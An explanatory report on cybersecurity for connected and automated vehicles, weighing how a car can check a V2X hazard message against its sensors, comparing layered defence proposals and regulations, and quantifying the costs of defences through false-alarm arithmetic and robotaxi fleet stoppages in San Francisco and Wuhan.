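### A stopped car that only the message reports

Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second receives a message from another vehicle saying that it has stopped in the same lane, 80 metres ahead. The car's own sensors do not detect that vehicle. Each layer of defence can help check whether the message is true, but none can establish this alone.

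The signature and time stamp are valid, so a registered device sent the message recently. The in-vehicle network shows no sign of an intruder who might have altered the message after it arrived. The sender's earlier messages show it slowing down, which fits the report. The cameras and LiDAR detect no car, and there are no unlabelled LiDAR points at that position either. The planner has a legal plan to continue at the same speed.

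When a message reports a stopped car that the sensors don't detect, whether to believe it depends mostly on whether the sensors could have detected a car there. Suppose that 99% of such messages are true, and that the sensors miss a stopped car in plain view once in 1,000 times. Out of 100,000 messages, 99,000 would be true, and the sensors would miss the car in 99 of these cases. The other 1,000 messages would be false, and the sensors would correctly detect nothing. So if the sensors have a clear view and detect nothing, the message is true in 99 of 1,099 cases, or about 9%. If a lorry blocks their view, the lack of a detection is not evidence against the message, which is still 99% likely to be true.

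| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Proper response |
|---|---|---|
| The message is false | Working sensors have a clear view of an empty lane, and other vehicles also report it empty | Slow gently until the evidence is strong, then disregard the message and report the sender |
| Something blocks the view | A lorry, a bend or the top of a hill lies in between | Treat the stopped car as real and be ready to stop before reaching it |
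| A sensor is faulty | The sensor also misses kerbs, signs or other things that should be visible | Rely on the remaining sensors and slow down; if they cannot cover the road, stop safely |

A false message doesn't prove an attack. The sender may have stopped in the next lane and reported the wrong lane because its satellite position was poor. The receiving car can respond to an error and an attack in the same way at first, because it must first determine whether the lane is blocked.

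If a sensor fault leaves the car unable to continue, the car should enter a minimal risk condition, a safe state that is usually a controlled stop. Doing so would be an overreaction to a single doubtful message, especially on a fast road with traffic behind.

The hardest case is a true message combined with an attack on the sensors. Zhu and colleagues hid a vehicle from a camera, LiDAR and radar together, and such an attack could produce exactly the same evidence as a false message when the sensors have a clear view. The 9% figure would then be much too low, because it assumes that the sensors miss cars only through ordinary error. A report from a third vehicle with a different view could help, but comparing the same three sensors again probably would not.

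The car does not have to decide at once. If it can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 40 metres to stop, so it has two seconds before it must begin. If it keeps its speed while it spends the first second gathering evidence, it has one second left. If it instead slows gently during that second, at 2 metres per second squared, it has about 1.6 seconds left, and a later emergency stop would be less severe. Slowing a little is therefore reasonable whichever explanation is true, as long as the car doesn't do it so often that false messages become an easy way to disrupt traffic.

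### Two layered designs from 2026

*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*, which Krishna Teja Medam proposed in August 2026, turns this kind of decision into explicit rules. Cars normally broadcast their position and speed ten times a second. Medam gives the receiving car 10 milliseconds to check a message and choose one of four actions:

- **Accept** it and pass it to the driving software.
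- **Drop** it if it fails a firm test, such as a valid certificate or a recent time stamp.
- **Quarantine** it if it looks suspicious, and use a safe default in the meantime.
- **Escalate** it to a roadside unit if the car cannot decide in time.

Under these rules, the message about the stopped car would be escalated because the sensors detect nothing at the reported position. The roadside unit then has up to 50 milliseconds to compare the message with observations from other vehicles. If at least one independent observation supports a reported hazard, the unit accepts the message despite its oddities. If none does, the unit rejects the message and warns the car. A cloud service later uses data from the whole fleet to improve the detectors.

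Medam is designed to escalate a doubtful message rather than drop it, because dropping a genuine emergency warning could cause the accident that the warning was meant to prevent. The roadside rule does not fully follow this principle. If the stopped car is around a bend where no other vehicle can see it, nobody can confirm the message, and the unit would reject a true warning. The rule would be safer if it distinguished between a lane that other vehicles saw was empty and a lane that no other vehicle could see. Where there is no roadside unit, the car quarantines the message instead and shares its observations with nearby vehicles.

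The proposal's main stated limit is that its check assumes an attacker can't falsify both a message and the sensor data that would contradict it. If both are false and agree, the message passes. Medam suggests using sensors that don't share weaknesses, or hardware that proves a sensor's output has not been altered. Such hardware would stop tampering inside the vehicle, but it has the same limit as a signature, because a camera can faithfully record a deceptive object.

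The layered design that Tsai and colleagues published in April 2026 focuses on keeping the car running after an attack. It gives important modules a verified backup, uses different sensors and algorithms, and periodically changes the software configuration so that an attacker has less to rely on. A coordinator monitors the parts for conflicts and controls when the system switches to a backup.

Its tests used the QCar, a small research vehicle. In one test, software tried to detect from the car's behaviour and sensor data whether something had blinded its depth camera. The best of seven methods classified 83.8% of about 89,000 samples correctly and detected 89.4% of the attack samples. Its published precision implies that it also flagged about 22% of normal samples. In a separate evaluation, the same method flagged only 4% of normal samples and missed no attack samples. The two results differ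 too much to treat the better one as typical.

The other test changed the files of the car's object detector while it drove. The defence computes a digital fingerprint of the files and compares it with a trusted one. It detected every change at speeds of up to 1.75 metres per second. In one experiment it detected the change within 0.03 seconds and then restored the correct files in 0.002 seconds. In a separate run, the car still stopped at a stop sign 10 seconds after the attack began. But the tests checked the files only every 1, 3 or 5 seconds. A change made just after a check could go undetected for nearly the whole interval, and a full-size car at 10 metres per second travels 50 metres in five seconds. The defence also can't detect attacks that fool the detector without changing its files.

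| Part of the design | Test |
|---|---|
| Medam: comparing messages with sensors | None |
| Medam: comparing vehicles at the roadside | None |
| Tsai and colleagues: detecting a blinded depth camera | Small research car |
| Tsai and colleagues: detecting altered files and switching to a backup | Small research car |
| Tsai and colleagues: defending the communication layer | None reported |
| Tsai and colleagues: coordinating the layers | None reported |
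| Tsai and colleagues: using different algorithms and changing the configuration | None reported |

Each tested part deals with one attack on one component. The parts meant to handle disagreement between layers are the most relevant to an attack on several components, but they remain proposals. A useful next test would create the same disagreement in a working car through different causes, such as a false message, a blocked view and a faulty sensor, and measure whether the car chose the right response each time.

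### What the rules require

ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, is the main international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. It requires developers to identify threats, assess the risks and manage them throughout a vehicle's life, but it lets developers choose the defences. Medam cites a 2023 analysis by Grimm and colleagues, which found that the standard includes sensor integrity in this process but specifies no technical measures to detect false data.

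UN Regulation No. 155, in force since January 2021, makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new vehicle types in countries that apply it. The manufacturer must have a system for managing cybersecurity, assess the risks to each vehicle type, and test whether the protections work. The United States does not use this approval system.

Neither text, as first adopted, prescribes a test in which several components are attacked together. Regulation 155 comes closer, because the risk assessment it requires must cover how parts of the vehicle interact with each other and with outside systems. An approval authority could reasonably ask for a combined test on that basis, but a manufacturer could argue that it had met the requirement by testing its protections one at a time. The regulation lists false V2X and satellite messages as threats, and the measure it lists against them is to verify that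 messages are authentic and unaltered, which would not expose a false report from a registered car.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, relies on Regulation 155 for cybersecurity, and its original version adds no combined test. A broader UN regulation for automated driving systems was due for a vote in June 2026, so the requirements may since have become stricter.

According to Medam, no existing automotive cybersecurity standard settles which actions an automatic security system can take without human approval. Medam suggests that early versions may have to have a person decide whether to drop or quarantine a message. For the car approaching a reported obstacle at 20 metres per second, that person would have about two seconds to decide.

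## What defences cost in speed, accuracy and availability

Each check for an attack takes time and computing power, and some need more data or extra equipment, so a car with two seconds to decide whether an obstacle is real can't run them all. A check can also make the car worse at ordinary driving, or stop it when nothing is wrong. *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) reviews 237 papers and proposes scoring defences on real-time capability, efficiency, adaptability to new threats and ease of interpretation. These criteria don't include the rate of false alarms, which may matter most to a passenger.

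### Delay and computation

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured several drawbacks of defences on the same two models. One was Supercombo, the network that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead in OpenPilot, Comma.ai's driver-assistance system. The other was YOLOv8, a widely used detector, which they set to detect only stop signs. They used recorded video and images, not a moving car.

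Simple image filtering took about 20 milliseconds per image, during which a car at 15 metres per second travels 30 centimetres. Using a diffusion model to rebuild a clean image from a disturbed one took 1 to 2 seconds, during which the same car travels 15 to 30 metres. A camera supplying ten images a second would deliver another 10 to 20 in that time. Chen and colleagues call this delay unacceptable, though they note that the method was not designed for real-time use. Retraining a model on examples of attacks adds no delay on the road, because it is done beforehand.

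The study doesn't name the computer it used, so the absolute times are a poor guide to speeds on a car's own hardware. The ratio is more informative, since a method that takes at least 50 times as long as filtering will probably be slower on any machine.

Checks on radio messages have a tighter time limit. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* allows 10 milliseconds to check each message. Messages are 100 milliseconds apart, so this leaves 90 milliseconds for the driving software. The proposal cites a V2X defence by Agrawal with a response time of 18 milliseconds, which would exceed the limit.

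Developers can often reduce a defence's delay by adding computing power. Randomised smoothing, for example, runs a model on many noisy copies of an input. If each run takes 10 milliseconds, 100 copies take one second on one processor. Ten processors could finish in a tenth of a second, but the car would have to carry, power and cool all ten.

### Accuracy when nothing is wrong

The same experiments show that a defence can reduce error in one situation and increase it in another. The table gives the average error, in metres, in the estimated distance to the vehicle ahead. A minus sign means that the model underestimated the distance.

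| Defence | Strongest attack, vehicle within 20 m | Strongest attack, vehicle 60–80 m away | Random noise, vehicle 60–80 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 8.5 | 0.1 |
| Median blurring | 25.6 | 2.2 | −1.9 |
| Random changes to the image, such as resizing | 5.0 | −21.3 | −24.2 |
| Retraining on a mixture of attacks | 5.8 | 1.5 | −43.0 |
| Diffusion repair | 5.0 | −3.8 | −5.3 |

The table's last column is the closest to ordinary driving, because the noise hardly affected the undefended model. Random resizing almost removed the danger at close range, but it made a distant vehicle appear more than 20 metres too close even when the image contained noise but no attack, so a car with that defence might brake unnecessarily for distant traffic.

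The error of 43 metres calls for more caution. Chen and colleagues attribute it to training that improved the model at close range and made it worse at long range. But at the same distance, the retrained model was wrong by less than 2 metres on average under each of the three real attacks, which should have been harder to handle than noise. A few bad frames could explain the 43-metre error as well as a general weakness. The result is a good reason to test a retrained model at every distance, but it is not an estimate of how much retraining usually reduces accuracy.

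Retraining can also weaken a model against attacks that the developer left out of the training data. Against a simple digital attack, YOLOv8's average precision was 72.7 out of 100 without any defence, but only 40.8 after training solely on physically altered stop signs. The mixed training set produced much more even results, which suggests that the choice of examples matters as much as the decision to retrain.

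### Bandwidth and extra hardware

Signing messages takes much less bandwidth than sharing enough data to check their contents. Suppose a car sends a 100-byte position message ten times a second, and its signature and certificate add 200 bytes. The data rate rises from 8 to 24 kilobits per second. Sharing a list of 30 detected objects, also ten times a second and at 50 bytes per object, would add 120 kilobits per second. Sharing a raw LiDAR scan of 100,000 points at the same rate, with 16 bytes per point, would add about 128 megabits per second, roughly a thousand times as much as the list.

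Comparing raw data gives a defence more evidence but uses more bandwidth. Sharing data only about a disputed area is a sensible compromise, but it needs another exchange of messages, so the car waits longer.

Every added sensor has to be calibrated and maintained as well as bought, and every added processor uses power. Drawing an extra 100 watts over a ten-hour shift uses one kilowatt-hour, enough to drive an electric car about 5 kilometres if it uses 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilometre.

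Parts added for security can also fail. If each of 20 sensors has a fault once in 10,000 hours, the car will have a faulty sensor about every 500 hours. This hardly matters if the car can finish its journey on the other 19, but if its rules require a stop whenever any sensor fails, each added sensor makes the service less reliable.

### What a 3% false positive rate means on the road

A false positive rate of 3% sounds low, and several of the defences for collaborative perception had rates of about that size. But a detector that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If 3% of them are wrong, the car gets

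36,000 × 0.03 = 1,080 false alarms an hour

or one every 3.3 seconds. No passenger would accept a car that braked for each of them.

A common remedy is to respond only after several alarms in a row. If errors are independent, the chance that three particular checks are all wrong is 0.03³, or 0.000027, so the car would respond to a false alarm about once an hour. Waiting for three alarms delays the response to an attack by up to 0.3 seconds if the detector misses no frames, and a car at 15 metres per second travels 4.5 metres in that time. The delay will often be longer, because the detector may miss some frames. If it detects an attack in 80% of frames, it raises an alarm on all of the first three only about half the time.

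Real errors are rarely independent from one frame to the next. Low sun, a dirty lens, an unusual lorry or a calibration error is still there a tenth of a second later. Suppose the overall rate is still 3%, but a false alarm in one frame has an 80% chance of continuing into the next. The alarms then come in runs that last five frames on average, so there are 1,080 ÷ 5 = 216 runs an hour. Of these, 64% last at least three frames (0.8² = 0.64), so the car would respond to about 138 false alarms an hour, compared with about one if the errors were independent.

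Waiting for a fourth or fifth alarm helps little in this case. A check with a different weakness is usually more useful than another result from the same check, because low sun that confuses a camera for ten frames may not affect the radar.

It also matters what a published rate counts. Some studies count frames, but others count objects, vehicles or whole scenes. The same 3% can describe a hopeless detector or an excellent one:

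| What the 3% refers to | Checks in an hour | False alarms in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Each object, with 20 in view in every frame | 720,000 | 21,600 |
| Each frame | 36,000 | 1,080 |
| Each 10-second scene | 360 | 11 |
| Each one-hour trip | 1 | 0.03 |

The rate at which Liu and colleagues' trust scores wrongly flagged honest vehicles, for instance, can't be multiplied by 36,000, because it is a rate per vehicle, not per frame. A developer needs the number of false alarms per hour of driving, measured on continuous recordings that include bad weather and difficult lighting. Short, separate scenes can't show how long a false alarm lasts.

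### Choosing a response

Attacks are presumably much rarer than ordinary errors, so most alarms will be false even with a good detector. If a car is attacked once in 10,000 hours of driving and its detector raises one false alarm an hour, only about one alarm in 10,000 is real. Any automatic response has to be tolerable in the other 9,999 cases.

Whether a response is worthwhile depends on how likely the alarm is to be real and on how much harm an unnecessary response would do. If p is the probability that the alarm is real, H is the harm that the response would prevent and C is the harm it causes when the alarm is false, the response is worthwhile if

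p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + H)

Suppose H is 1,000 units. If slowing gently has a penalty of 1 unit, the car should do it when the alarm has more than about a 0.1% chance of being real. If stopping in a traffic lane has a penalty of 100 units, the car should stop only when that chance exceeds 9%. An alarm with a 0.01% chance of being real justifies another quick check, but not slowing or stopping. If that check detects 99% of attacks, wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms and doesn't share the detector's weaknesses, a positive result raises the probability to about 1%. The car should then slow down but not stop.

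These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true rate of attacks. The calculation still shows why using the same alarm threshold for every response is a poor design. A car needs a low threshold for mild responses and a much higher one for drastic ones.

| Response | When it is suitable | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore a source | The remaining sources can still supply the information | The car has less protection against the next fault |
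| Slow down | The evidence is unclear and there is room to slow | Traffic behind may not expect it |
| Ask remote staff | A person can answer the question, and the car can wait safely | Staff may be busy, or the network may be down |
| Enter a minimal risk condition | The car cannot continue safely | The car may block the road or strand its passengers |

Ignoring a source reduces redundancy. A car that wrongly excludes one of its three position sensors can no longer outvote a false reading from another. A defence should therefore be able to readmit an excluded source, for instance after its readings have agreed with the others for a period.

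Remote staff can help one car in an unusual situation, but they are much less useful when many cars need help at once. Suppose 829 cars each send one request an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to handle. About seven people can do the work if the requests are evenly spaced. If each car sends ten requests an hour, the operator needs about 69 people, and cars will wait until enough staff are available.

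### When whole fleets stopped

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco while Waymo had 829 robotaxis in the affected area. No attack was involved, but what followed is some of the best evidence of the drawbacks a cautious response can have.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a blackout, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and added to the congestion. The cars mostly managed well at first, but a Waymo director told a city hearing that the difficulty grew as the blackout lasted into the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

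The fullest account of the effects is SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city's transport agency filed with the state regulator. Using figures that Waymo disclosed, it counts 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. In 96% of them the car eventually continued by itself, and up to 64 needed someone to retrieve the car. (The page about the hearing by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, not of vehicles.)

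The delays caused by stopped cars harmed other people, even when the car later drove on and the stop might look like a success for the safety system. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked firefighters on their way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, lasting more than two and a half hours in total, and spent most of that time on hold. SFMTA warns that its records can't fully separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the blackout, and that staff probably recorded too few incidents because they had more urgent work.

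Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that the power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals, so the cars were more likely to need remote help when it was harder to reach. At the hearing, according to SFCTA, Waymo apologised but declined to disclose how many remote operators it had for each car. Without that number, outsiders can't judge how large a surge in requests for help the service could handle.

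A stoppage in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026 shows more directly why stopping isn't always safe. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis were affected and that many halted in the middle of the road. Police reported no injuries, but Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) describes minor collisions and passengers stranded on an expressway. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) describes one passenger who was stuck on an elevated ring road and chose to stay in the car because of the heavy traffic beside it. His journey took nearly two hours instead of the usual 20 minutes.

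The cause is less certain than in San Francisco. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang's outlet that the cars had probably lost communication with the company's central system and should ideally have pulled over. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published 100 days later, states as fact that this loss triggered the stops. But Baidu had not disclosed the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Police called the stoppage a system failure, and none of these accounts reports an attack.

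The stoppage lasted a few hours, but Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan only in August, after a four-month break. San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, reports that China also suspended authorisations for robotaxis for several months and resumed them in July. An operator that counts only the minutes its cars spend stationary will badly underestimate how much availability it loses in a mass stop.

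In a smaller case on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that some ran out of charge and blocked traffic themselves. Waymo blamed congestion, and again nobody reported an attack.

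These events have a common cause, as an attack on several sensors does, but the components affected are whole vehicles. A stop that is safe for one car may be dangerous when a hundred cars make it together, because they block the routes that emergency services and recovery crews need. A safety case that covers only one vehicle at a time will miss this. Deliberate attacks make the problem more serious, because if a defence stops every car after the same kind of alarm, anyone who can trigger that alarm can disrupt a city without causing a crash.

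A better minimal risk condition would have the car stop somewhere out of the way without outside help. China's new rules move in this direction. Under the April proposal, a system whose user fails to take over must be able to change lanes and stop where it won't obstruct traffic, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026). A later draft required a car that loses its connection or remote assistance to handle the situation with its own systems, 凤凰网科技 reports. Cars with no human driver may not rely on remote staff to do the driving, according to Global China EV's *LiDAR mandate in China's first L3/L4 self-driving standard for 2027 debunked*. The final standard takes effect on 1 July 2027, TechNode reports.

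Pulling over has its own risks, because a car relies on its sensor data and position estimate to cross a lane. If several of these inputs seem false, slowing to a stop in its own lane may be the safest option left. Developers therefore need more than one minimal risk condition, and a way to choose between them based on which components still seem reliable.

### Whether security always costs performance

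The evidence doesn't support the claim that every gain in security makes a car slower, less accurate or less available.

Some checks reuse work that the vehicle already does. A Kalman filter, for example, compares each reading with its prediction anyway. If the typical size of the difference is σ, a basic check flags a reading when

|measurement − prediction| > k × σ

where k is a number that the designer chooses. The filter has already calculated everything except the final comparison, which takes a negligible amount of time. The check still has false alarms, however, so a defence that costs almost nothing in computing can be expensive in needless braking.

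Other defences also help in ordinary conditions. When Chen and colleagues added random noise to images, similar to what a camera might produce at night, YOLOv8 found only 63% of the stop signs. It found 90% with median blurring and 98% with diffusion repair. Comparing camera and LiDAR data can also reveal a loose mounting or a late time stamp, whether or not an attacker caused it. Because faults happen every day, developers may find such checks easier to justify than defences that help only during an attack.

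But in other cases protection does conflict with performance. Random resizing improved the distance estimate at close range but ruined it further away, and Waymo's confirmation requests protected individual cars but slowed the whole fleet. One kind of protection can also conflict with another, as when a filter against false radio warnings drops a genuine one. Whether a defence does more good than harm depends on the fault, the distance, the traffic and the number of cars, so a single figure for its effect on performance is not very useful.

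### Checking more when the risk is higher

How much delay a defence can acceptably add depends on where the car is driving. Demontis and colleagues note that a system driving on a motorway among human drivers must respond in real time, while small delays may be acceptable in an area without people. Defences therefore often have little time to run in the situations where careful checking matters most.

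A defence can save time by checking only what could change the car's plan, as the defence by Zhang, Zhang and Mao does for shared data. If a detailed check takes 2 milliseconds per object, checking 40 objects in sequence takes 80 milliseconds, while checking only the three that could enter the car's path takes 6 milliseconds.

Another is to slow down before the checks are needed. A car's stopping distance is

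d = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t is the delay before it brakes and a is its deceleration. At 15 metres per second, with a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 22.5 metres to stop if it brakes at once. Waiting 0.3 seconds for three alarms adds 4.5 metres. If the car had been travelling at about 13.6 metres per second, it could have waited the 0.3 seconds and still stopped within 22.5 metres. A reduction in speed of less than 10% pays for the whole delay, which seems a fair price near a crossing and a poor one on an empty road.

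The risk estimate must not depend entirely on the data the checks are meant to protect. If an attack hides a pedestrian, a car that judges risk by counting detected pedestrians will run fewer checks when it needs more. Speed limits, the time of day and mapped crossings give some independent evidence, though maps can be wrong too. Basic checks should run all the time, with more demanding ones added as the risk rises.

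Sometimes a car should check less. After the blackout, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This makes sense because a dark signal is unusual on a normal evening but expected during a power cut. However, a car's caution now depends on another outside message, which needs the same scrutiny as any other.
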